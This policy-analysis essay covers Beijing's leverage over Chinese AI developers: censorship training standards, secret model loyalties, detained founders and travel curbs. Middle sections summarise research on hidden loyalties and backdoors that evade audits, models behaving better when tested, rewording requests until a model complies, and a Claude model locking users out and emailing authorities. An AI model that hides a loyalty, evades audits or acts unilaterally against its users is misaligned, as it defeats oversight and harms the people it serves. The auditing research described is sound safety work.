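The state's position would change if one firm pulled ahead. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ministry's output falls by 10% during a 180-day changeover to another supplier. It loses 18 days of work, once. If the new model then gets through 2% less work than the old one, the ministry loses about 7 more days a year. If the new model gets through 30% less, the ministry loses about 110 days a year. Competition among suppliers would shorten the changeover, but it would not reduce the yearly loss if all the rivals were equally far behind. A real ministry might be able to drop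 the old model's most demanding tasks with little harm.

The American government seems to have wanted Anthropic's better model, Mythos, even while it was removing the company's older ones. In her August ruling, the California judge observed that officials were discussing using Mythos for a range of sensitive work while defending the ban in court. The Pentagon had said it could manage without Anthropic, and it apparently could for the tasks it had been giving Claude. But Mythos could do things that few other models could, and officials were soon talking to the company again.

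Stored copies of open-weight models protect the state against a sudden cut-off, but they become outdated. AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year. If that trend held, a security service relying on a year-old copy would face a developer whose systems could manage hacking tasks almost six times as long as the copy could. The service could narrow the gap by switching to a rival's newer model, so the state is best protected when it has both stored copies and rival developers. A copy also keeps whatever its developer trained into it, including refusals of the kind that worried the Pentagon, although a ministry with the weights and some skilled staff can retrain it.

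Beijing's planned export controls could weaken this safeguard. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so a developer that cannot get an export licence will probably stop publishing them, and Chinese ministries would lose their free copies. They would have to ask the developer for the weights or use its hosted service. Smaller offices would tend to use the hosted service, because a model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 20 expensive chips even if only a handful of people use it. The developer could slow that service down, quietly substitute a weaker model or switch it off. In October 2025 the CAC and the NDRC told local governments to share models rather than each build their own, with counties using systems run by cities and provinces. Shared hosting would spare small offices from relying on the developer's servers, provided developers still handed over the weights of their best models.

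## Training models to uphold Party values

A ministry that holds a model's weights can retrain its own copy, but that doesn't change the company's copies. The Party-state still has some influence over those, because every public chatbot in China must uphold "core socialist values" and developers train their models accordingly. If this training instilled those values deeply enough, a company's AI might refuse to help its founder defy Beijing. As the company handed more of its work to AI, such refusals would matter more, and Party cells and informants would matter less.

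### The rule and its test

Article 4 of the 2023 Interim Measures prohibits generative AI services from producing, among other things, incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, separatism, and anything that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. In February 2024 TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published TC260-003, a technical document on how companies should test for such content. It includes a keyword library and banks of test questions, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

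The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks. Eight are political risks concerning core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest range from leaked trade secrets to unreliable medical advice. The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the eight political risks, and updates it every month. It also writes separate banks of at least 500 questions the model must refuse and at least 500 it must answer.

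| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

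The model must answer questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. The developer has to change the model itself because the 90% mark applies to the model's unprocessed output, before any filter blocks bad answers.

CSET doubts how closely developers will follow the standards while they are rushing to release new models.

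### From training data to the app

A developer can influence a model's politics at several stages. Before pretraining, it has to reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", and filter the rest. In post-training, it trains the model to imitate approved answers, or uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers and penalise bad ones. It can also add filters to the finished model. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

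Only the filters disappear when somebody downloads the weights. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, an audit from 2025, researchers sent 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's R1 through the company's programming interface, and the service returned an error message for some of them. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers can interrupt an answer or overwrite it, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

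The state also affects pretraining without ordering developers to do anything, because it decides what stays on the Chinese internet. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that examined how Chinese propaganda gets into training data and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use to train language models. Developers outside China use such data too. This influence is harder for a company to escape than a rule about chatbots, but it affects what a model learns as fact about China without instructing the model whom to obey.

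### What the models refuse

The most careful comparison of Chinese and foreign models is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Pan and Xu. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with most of them. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%.

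Some Chinese models also gave false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology does not explain it. Switching from Chinese to English changed the results less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, so the language of the training data does not explain all of the gap either. The researchers tested a version of ChatGLM released before the 2023 rules took effect, which may be why it refused so little. Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove that regulation caused the censorship.

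Chinese developers have a lot of discretion over how their models treat the Party. *R1dacted* (2025) gathered 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censors and gave them to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ clearly refused only 13, though it may have given slanted answers to others, which this count would miss. Even so, two companies subject to the same regulator had trained their models to behave quite differently.

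### How deep the training goes

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that in 96% of refusals by DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative of R1, the reasoning that normally precedes an answer stopped almost as soon as it began. When made to skip its reasoning, however, the model refused only 3 of 100 questions, so the missing reasoning seems to accompany refusals more than it causes them. The model appears to recognise a forbidden topic and break off, rather than weigh whether a request would harm the Party.

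Models trained to censor facts usually still contain them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used 90 questions on which a Qwen model often gave false answers, and a list of more than 1,500 facts that a good set of answers would mention. Over ten attempts at each question, a smaller Qwen model's answers included 26% of the facts. After the model was trained on general examples of honesty, none of them about the censored subjects, its answers included 73%. The new examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have contained them.

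They also got much more truthful answers from larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B, without changing any weights. They did this either by first showing the model 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions or by giving it ordinary text to continue instead of a question. But no method removed every false answer, and the paper cites earlier work in which supposedly "decensored" models still refused some questions.

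Other groups have removed most of the censorship from R1 permanently. Perplexity, an American search company, released a retrained version about a month after R1 came out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes one group of researchers that trained R1 further on factual answers to questions it used to avoid, and another that identified the weights most associated with censorship and edited or removed them. Both groups reported that the model kept most of its general ability. The company that trained the model can do this more easily than outsiders working from a downloaded file, because it has the original data and engineers who know how they put the behaviour in.

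### A request from the founder

A founder who wanted to mislead the authorities would rarely need to mention a forbidden topic. He might ask his AI to help write the company's next submission to the CAC. The list of 31 risks does not include helping a company deceive a regulator. The closest entries are endangering the national interest and a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, and a polite letter to an official would not look like either. A request to hack a ministry is more obviously hostile, but he could describe the ministry's network as a training exercise.

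Training a model to protect the Party in conversation might give it a broader attachment to the Party. There is some evidence that the effects of training can spread in this way. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model to encourage extremists to act on behalf of one politician. When they used only examples of the desired behaviour, the model also encouraged action on behalf of other politicians in 19 of 100 tests. When they added examples in which the model refused to help the others, the number fell to zero. The Chinese standard also requires counterexamples, which are questions that a model must answer. These teach the model to keep its refusals narrow and so make a general loyalty less likely.

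Even if the training did carry over, the pass marks are too low for this purpose. Suppose a model refuses a disloyal request 95% of the time, as the standard requires for forbidden questions, and the founder keeps asking. If the attempts were independent, the chance that the model agrees at least once would be 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will tend to refuse similar ones. But the founder can reword the request as often as he likes, and nobody outside the company would know that he had tried.

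A firm's leader could probably get its model to comply, because developers can keep versions of their models that seldom refuse anything. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a "helpful-only" version of Anthropic's Claude to generate examples of bad behaviour for training test models. Neither the Chinese standard nor the 2023 Measures covers internal use, so a company could pass every test with its public chatbot and run its research on a model that never received the political training.

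The existing rules therefore give Beijing almost no protection against a developer. If anything, training gives the developer power over the state, since the developer decides what goes into the models that ministries and the army use.

### Secret loyalties

A founder has no reason to hide an AI system's loyalty to him from his own staff if AI has replaced most of them, but secrecy matters when a model leaves the company. If an army bought a model that was secretly loyal to its developer, the model would perform normally until the army and the developer came into conflict.

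*AI-enabled coups* describes how such a loyalty could pass from one model to the next. Without any engineer knowing, the head of a company could tell his AI workforce to build it into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after, until systems with the same loyalty were running military equipment. The report says a developer well ahead of its overseers would be especially hard to catch, and recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the model.

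Lamerton and Roger built the first working examples of a narrow secret loyalty, using three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and behaved almost exactly like the originals in other conversations. The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the first words of the model's reply. An auditor who didn't know which politician the model favoured detected the loyalty 0% of the time, even after learning which situations triggered it.

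Auditors who knew the politician did better, though no method succeeded in more than 17% of answers. This is still encouraging for Beijing, because the obvious suspect is always the founder or his company. If one answer in six reveals the loyalty, an inspector who asks 20 times has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. But 17% was the best result for any method and model. When the researchers mixed the loyal examples into much larger amounts of ordinary data, the best rate fell to one answer in 30 and most methods found nothing. The people who checked the answers also knew beforehand what the loyalty looked like.

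Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it had the best additional tool, which gave the audited model many pieces of text to continue.

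The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. They taught some models with documents describing the behaviour and others with conversations demonstrating it. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. A developer with something to hide would presumably choose the hardest type.

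Access to the weights helped surprisingly little. Tools that read the model's internal calculations, which require the weights, did worse than the best questioning tools, and on the hardest models they did worse than ordinary conversation. A ministry with a full copy of a model might therefore still fail to detect a loyalty trained into it. A security service might do better than these results suggest, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. But a loyalty that a company built in throughout training might be harder to find than one that researchers added at the end.

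A loyalty may be easier to find in the training data than in the model. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 samples of 100 conversations from their training data and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data carried the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were loyal ones. When about 3% did, one of the three with the worst rating was. An auditor could detect a much lower share by reading more conversations. If one in 10,000 carried the loyalty, about 30,000 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and software can read that many cheaply.

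Screening training data for a hidden loyalty to the founder works only if the company hands over the real data and the examples that teach the loyalty look suspicious to the screening software. Lamerton and Roger cite recent research in which harmless-looking data passed on hidden traits. China's national standard already requires developers to check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue. But assessors verify this by reviewing the company's technical plans and its records of the checks, so a founder who had ordered the loyalty would also control the evidence.

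### What a real check would need

Beijing could test whether a model would help its developer deceive the state. An inspector could place the model in a simulated company, let it discover an undeclared training run, and have a manager ask it to prepare accounts that omit the run. If officials kept the scenarios secret, the developer could not train the model to pass them. Officials could also ask the model whether its own answers were true, since Casademunt and colleagues found that censored Qwen models could recognise their own false statements almost as well as an uncensored model could.

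The inspectors would need the weights and proof that the company was using those weights. The proof would be harder to get. A fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file, would show whether the model on a particular server matched the inspectors' copy, because changing a single weight changes the code. But the company could run another model elsewhere, so officials would have to know about all of its chips and what each was doing. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave better than usual.

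Officials could go further and do the last stage of training themselves. They would need engineers, chips and the developer's weights, and they would have to repeat the work for every new version. It is also unclear how long the effect would last. In earlier experiments that Lamerton and Roger cite, backdoors survived later safety training, but Casademunt and colleagues found that further training on ordinary chat data weakened censorship. Like censorship, political loyalty would probably have to influence a model in many situations, so it might wear off in the same way. The state could prevent this by barring the company from retraining the model, but that would require controlling the company's computers, and a state with that much control would hardly need a loyal model.

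The most ambitious possibility is to train a model to report on its developer. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had done something similar in tests. When testers showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing, gave it control of a computer and told it to take initiative, it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. A Chinese developer's agents could notify the CAC if they saw signs of a concealed model. Such agents could replace the human informants the state would lose if AI did the research, and a founder who suspected they might report him would have to be careful even if they never did.

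But false alarms would be a problem. If the company's agents did a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the CAC would receive 100 false reports a day and might soon stop reading them. The agents would also need a connection to the outside that the company couldn't cut. The founder could avoid using these agents for sensitive work by switching to a rival's open-weight model, or he could stage fake offences to see whether his agents reported them and then retrain the ones that did. He would have to worry about each of ten thousand engineers separately, but because all copies of a model share the same weights, he would have to find and remove the disposition to report only once.

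## Detaining or sidelining founders

The Party-state has usually put pressure on founders directly, from summoning them for a talk to detaining them. An AI system that reported on its developer would be a new way to watch founders.

Chinese officials can detain a founder without charging him. The country's supervisory commissions, anti-corruption bodies that work alongside the Party's discipline inspectors, can hold a suspect for three months, extend that by another three, and deny him a lawyer throughout. A 2025 amendment allows longer detention in serious cases. Most of the people the commissions hold are officials, but they can also hold businesspeople they suspect of bribing officials.

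### Jack Ma and Ant

Jack Ma co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay. Ant also arranged loans for consumers and small firms, collecting fees while banks supplied most of the money. In October 2020 it was about to sell roughly $37 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest stock-market listing ever.

On 24 October Ma gave a speech in Shanghai with senior financial regulators in the audience. He said that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent only against collateral, and compared the international rules on bank capital to a club for the elderly. He also said that China was "too good at controlling" but lacked the ability to monitor. People close to him had suggested that he soften the speech, according to *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020),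 which draws on interviews with officials, executives and investors who spoke on condition of anonymity.

Ma's speech infuriated several senior regulators, who began compiling reports on Ant, including one on how its credit products encouraged poor and young people to run up debts. Party leaders then asked for a thorough investigation. The speech also led regulators to rush to finish lending rules they had long been planning, according to Caixin's *Billionaire Jack Ma Pays High Price for Challenging Regulators* (2020). The draft, published on 2 November, required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant had only 2% of its loans on its own balance sheet. If the rule had applied to all of them, Ant would have needed 15 times as much of its own money to lend the same amount.

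The same day, four regulators summoned Ma, Ant's chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the listing. Its reasons included the "supervisory interviews" with the three men and the changing rules. Ant then suspended the Hong Kong sale.

Ma vanished from public view for 88 days. He reappeared on 20 January 2021 in a 50-second video for rural teachers, according to DW's *Jack Ma reappears after government crackdown* (2021). No evidence has emerged that anyone detained him. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance over merchants.

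Jack Ma lost control of Ant in January 2023. Until then he had controlled more than half the votes through a company that managed two partnerships of shareholders. Under the new arrangement, ten people, including Ma, managers and staff, voted independently of one another. Ant also added a fifth independent director, giving independent members a board majority, according to RTHK's *Ant Group shake-up sees Jack Ma give up control* (2023). Ma's share of the votes fell to about 6.2%, according to a Reuters calculation cited in Gulf News' *Is Jack Ma back?* The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that regulators approved of the change but had not demanded it. It may therefore be wrong to call it a forced sale of control, although after two years of pressure regulators may not have needed to demand it.

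Alipay worked normally throughout. Hu resigned in March 2021, but Jing kept his job. In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan, and a share buyback then valued it at $78.5 billion, a quarter of its value at the 2020 offer price. Ant stayed profitable, earning about 10.6 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026. The new rules and the cancelled listing hurt the business far more than Ma's absence, which did little direct harm because he had no executive job at Ant and had already stepped down as Alibaba's chairman in 2019.

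Ma has since recovered much of his standing. He attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. In June 2026 he planted rice outside Hangzhou with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and with Jing, who was still Ant's chairman, according to DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (2026). He also kept a seat on the five-member committee that proposes candidates for Alibaba's board. Other founders could conclude that defying Beijing in public brings heavy losses and that a founder who gives way keeps his freedom and most of his fortune, and both conclusions would give them more reason to comply.

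Regulators were surprised by the scale of Ant's lending when they read the documents it filed for its listing, so Ma's criticism of their monitoring was partly fair. Ant disclosed what it was doing because it wanted to sell shares, and officials could block the sale. A developer that stayed private would not file such documents.

### Bao Fan and Xiao Jianhua

Bao Fan founded the investment bank China Renaissance in 2005 and became rich by arranging mergers among Chinese internet companies. In February 2023 the bank announced it had lost contact with him. Within two weeks it said he was helping the authorities (Du 2023, *Bao Fan, one of Asia’s most prolific dealmakers, was declared missing*). Officials never publicly explained why they took him, although press reports linked the case to an investigation of a former colleague.

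The bank couldn't publish its accounts on time, and trading in its shares stopped from April 2023 to September 2024. Bao resigned in early 2024, citing his health and family, and a co-founder, Xie Yi Jing, took over his duties, according to finews.asia's *China Renaissance Founder Resurfaces*. By September 2024 the turmoil had hurt the business, Fortune (2024) reported. Deals among Chinese start-ups had also become scarce in those years, so Bao's absence can't explain the whole decline. But a bank of this kind depends on its founder's contacts, which Xie could not inherit.

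The authorities released Bao in August 2025 or shortly before. He still owned nearly 49% of the shares, according to The Nation's *Prominent Chinese financier Bao Fan freed after over two years in detention* (2025), but he has no part in running the bank day to day.

Xiao Jianhua's company, Tomorrow Holdings, secretly controlled banks, insurers and brokerages through layers of shareholders and nominees. In January 2017 men reportedly took him from a Hong Kong hotel to the mainland. His group carried on without him for more than two years. In 2019 regulators took over Baoshang Bank, which had lent to other Tomorrow companies and kept the loans off its books, according to Bangkok Post's *China jails 'disappeared' tycoon for 13 years*. In July 2020 they seized nine more firms, including four insurers and two trust companies. Tomorrow questioned the purpose of the seizure in a WeChat post that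 disappeared within hours, according to Radio Free Asia's *Shanghai court jails tycoon Xiao Jianhua for 13 years for financial crimes*.

A Shanghai court sentenced Xiao to 13 years in prison in August 2022 and fined his company about 55 billion yuan. The state newspaper China Daily reported that the court was lenient because he had surrendered, pleaded guilty and helped to restore the losses. The claim that he surrendered seems inconsistent with the reports from the hotel. His help with the losses is easier to believe, since few others can have known who held which assets for him.

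### Stopping, redirecting and acquiring

Officials may want to stop a firm from doing something, redirect its work to their own purposes, or acquire its capability and use it without the firm. They stopped Ant's listing and redirected its lending. They acquired whole businesses from Xiao, and administrators could run them because the licences, deposits, insurance policies and most of the staff stayed in place. With Bao, they seem to have wanted the man himself or his evidence, and the damage to his bank was a side effect.

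A frontier AI developer's capability lies in its model weights and its researchers rather than in its founder, who contributes money and judgement and may or may not have the passwords. The knowledge of how to train a better model belongs to a few hundred researchers, who remember which methods worked and which failed. As AI takes over research, more of that knowledge will lie in the AI systems themselves and in the code and records they produce.

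| Where the capability lies | What detaining the founder does to it | What the state needs to acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing, since the file still works | A copy, and evidence that it is the best model |
| Researchers' knowledge | Slows their work if they are frightened or loyal to him | Their willing effort |
| AI agents doing research | Nothing, unless he has to approve their work | Credentials that the agents accept |
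| The founder's judgement | Removes it while he is away | His cooperation, or an equally good successor |

Detaining a founder works best as a way to stop a firm from acting. People may be afraid to sign a funding deal or launch a model while he is missing. A pause would also shrink the firm's lead. If a developer made no progress for the 88 days that Ma was out of sight, while its rivals' cyber abilities doubled every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimates, the rivals' models would end the pause able to handle hacking tasks about one and a half times as long as before. But a firm that was 18 months ahead would still be 15 months ahead. And if AI agents did the research, they could keep working in the founder's absence, so the firm might lose almost none of its lead.

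To redirect a firm, the state needs someone inside to give new orders, and a frightened founder will often give them. Officials can easily check whether he has published a model's weights or taken a military contract. They would have much more trouble telling whether his best researchers were still trying, because researchers under duress can meet every deadline while keeping their good ideas to themselves.

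Acquiring the capability requires the most cooperation from a detained founder. He can reveal passwords, name the people who hold copies of the weights and tell his staff to cooperate, but he probably can't train the next model alone. Investigators could check Xiao's statements against bank records and share registers, but no register lists the models a developer keeps for internal use, so a founder could pass off last year's model as the newest.

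The state seized the nine firms almost three and a half years after Xiao's removal from Hong Kong. An insurer's policies still have value after such a delay, but an AI model that old would be worth very little.

### DeepSeek without Liang

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the state because so much depends on Liang Wenfeng, who runs it and controls almost all its votes. OpenAI and Anthropic's shares are spread among many investors and several founders, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models*. Beijing would only have to persuade Liang, and no outside shareholder has enough votes to protect him.

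Ant's case also shows how the state could take Liang's control without taking his shares. Ma's votes ran through a company that managed partnerships, and Liang controls outsiders' money in the same way, through a company of his own. A new voting agreement could transfer a large part of DeepSeek's votes to other people in a day while leaving him a billionaire.

He would have to sign it, though. If he refused, he would remain the owner even in detention, as Bao did for more than two years. A court could confiscate his shares after convicting him, but Xiao was sentenced five and a half years after he disappeared. In the meantime, the one person with the votes to appoint a new chief executive would be in custody. Officials could install their own manager, and the staff would have to decide whether to follow that manager.

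Liang would also be hard to replace. He directs the research closely enough that his name appears on some of the company's technical papers. In the leaked transcript of his talk to investors, which DeepSeek has not authenticated, he repeatedly mentions "restraint", meaning low profit margins and open models, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). One of Jiang's sources said Liang told investors he had no interest in anything that didn't make the models more intelligent. A professional manager would probably give more thought to customers and revenue, so officials who removed Liang might make the company more ordinary without making it more useful.

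Chinese officials might accept researchers leaving DeepSeek because of its founder's arrest. The researchers could join Alibaba or ByteDance, and the Party-state would keep their skills as long as they stayed in China. Scattering the people who built a dangerous lead would also break it up. This would no longer work once a few of them could maintain the lead with the weights and enough chips.

Chinese authorities have already investigated an executive at Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer. Li Cheng, its head of market operations, was cooperating with them by November 2024, and they later placed him under formal investigation over alleged kickbacks from brokerage commissions, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek-Linked Quant Fund Caught Up in Kickback Scandal* (2025). Nothing suggests that the case was aimed at Liang. Li had no role in DeepSeek's research, and his loss had no visible effect on it.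 DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But the case shows that officials could find an ordinary criminal matter to question Liang about without mentioning AI.

### Deputies, successors and AI systems

Officials may not need a founder's cooperation if his arrest frightens everyone else into complying. Ant promised to "embrace" regulation as soon as its listing was suspended. Colin Huang resigned as chairman of the e-commerce company Pinduoduo in March 2021, and ByteDance's Zhang Yiming announced in May that he would step down as chief executive. Neither blamed the government, and both may have had other reasons, but few Chinese founders have criticised regulators in public since Ma did.

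A deputy also has less to gain from defiance than a founder. In the earlier model, a founder for whom independence is worth 1,000 should defy the state if his chance of success exceeds 17.5%. A deputy who faces the same punishment, but for whom independence is worth only 100, should do so only if his chance exceeds 70%, and seeing the founder detained will hardly raise his estimate of that chance.

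This argument is strong for companies like Ant, whose remaining managers understood the business and could run it under new rules. But even at such companies, fear has a limited effect on managers. Those at Tomorrow Holdings published their protest when Xiao had been in custody for more than three years.

The argument also assumes that the people who are frightened are the ones in control. Ma is still the most famous person connected with Alibaba, but Eddie Wu directly leads the group that contains its Qwen business, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* (2026), so arresting Ma would not affect Qwen. At a smaller developer, the person with practical control might be an engineer officials have never heard of, who administers the computers and can copy the weights or start a training run. Officials could find him by questioning the staff if they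 knew to look for someone other than the founder.

Even obedient deputies might be unable to give the state control of a firm's AI system. Suppose AI agents do most of a company's research and accept changes to their goals only from someone with a digital key that the founder holds. After his arrest, a terrified deputy may want to do whatever officials ask, but he could only switch off the machines, not redirect the agents. The founder might also have left instructions for the agents to continue without him, or to delete the model weights if he failed to log in for three days. Deletion would be enough if officials only wanted to stop the firm, but to keep the capability they would have to make him log in within three days.

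Few companies would let one person hold the only key to their systems, because losing the key or its holder could destroy the business. Engineers normally want several people to have access, and the state can pressure any of them. DeepSeek has not said who holds such access. A founder preparing to resist Beijing would have a reason to accept the risk. If officials arrested him without knowing about the key, they might be left with staff who were willing to obey but unable to carry out their orders.

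## Travel controls on researchers and their families

Officials can question a founder or make an engineer hand over a password only if they can reach them. Since early 2025 the Party-state has made it harder for leading AI researchers to leave China, and in September 2026 it reportedly began to restrict their spouses and children as well. Only one of these controls, a State Council regulation, has been published. The evidence for the others comes almost entirely from journalists' unnamed sources.

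### From advice to approval

The controls began as advice. At the end of February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to the newspaper, officials feared that travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at Washington's request in 2018. People who travelled anyway had to report in detail on their contacts when they came home, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. GZERO Media (2025) notes that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang,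 DeepSeek's home province, and did not amount to a ban.

DeepSeek's staff soon faced stricter controls. The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* cites three people familiar with the company who said its executives had forbidden some of the staff developing its models to travel abroad freely. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that these employees had to surrender their passports, and that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the authorities gave the order. DeepSeek employed about 130 people at the time, and it is unclear how many had to give up their passports.

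If Liang Wenfeng's managers collected the passports without a state order, they could return them whenever they liked, and the control would fail as soon as the company turned against the state.

*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says that by May 2026 selected founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers had only had to report their travel plans. Beijing had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned enterprises, but seldom by the staff of private companies. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country rather than for their rank or employer. They have published no criteria, and Bloomberg could not establish how widely the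 rule applied.

### Decree No. 841

The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted Decree No. 841, a regulation on exit and entry, on 22 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September (Mok 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*). Article 4 gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving the country (translated in Sinocism 2026, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*).

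| What the person did | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally, and received administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's provincial government once a diplomatic mission or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
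| Broke rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments | No period stated |

The third ground is the loosest and the most likely to affect AI researchers. The first applies only after the authorities have punished someone. The third requires a violation, but the article does not expressly require a court or regulator to have already established it, and possible harm is enough.

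The export rules determine what counts as a violation, and they are expanding. The Ministry of Commerce's October 2026 draft would add 23 AI technologies to its export control catalogue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) advise technology companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or conversation could count as a transfer. A researcher who explained an unpublished training method over dinner in Singapore might therefore give officials a reason to stop him from leaving China again after he returned.

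Article 3 may be just as useful to officials. It requires travellers to give true reasons for their trips and lets immigration officers ask for documents and electronic data to check them. Anyone who makes a false statement can be refused exit. An engineer who said he was going on holiday when he had arranged a job interview would break this rule even if he transferred no technology.

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The authority need not do so if this could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters, so a person might discover the ban only at the airport and never learn the reason for it.

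The government presents the decree as a narrow measure. The National Immigration Administration told the state newspaper Global Times that it would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). The article also cites an unnamed professor at China People's Police University, who said the technology clause applies only if someone has broken the relevant rules and the conduct may also endanger industrial or technological security. The newspaper compared it with American and Australian laws that let the authorities refuse a passport on security grounds. Song and Guan agree with much of this reading, writing that the decree creates no general system of exit approval and that officials may not bar people merely because of their job or employer.

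Critics worry about who interprets the conditions. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country* (2026) that national security now has such a broad meaning that people could easily face bans without even the basic protections the text promises. Human Rights Watch (2025) gives some support to this concern, reporting that authorities were already refusing passports to ordinary citizens from places they associated with online fraud or illegal emigration.

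The Chinese government is right that the text does not bar AI researchers as a group. But the ministry that writes the export rules can also decide who has broken them, and a person who doesn't know the reason for a ban can hardly contest it. The comparison with other countries is fair on the grounds for a ban but weaker on remedies, since an American refused a passport can challenge the refusal in a court that the US government does not control.

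### The approval list and the families

The decree does not account for the approval list, because its third ground depends on what a person has done, while the list reportedly depends on how important the person is. The immigration administration's assurances were about the decree, so they do not show whether the list exists. Officials may be relying on other laws, such as China's state secrets law, which requires people in posts with access to secrets to get approval before going abroad. However, no official has said that a private company's AI researchers hold such posts.

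On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, and that government departments had already notified several people (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covered every restricted person's family. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

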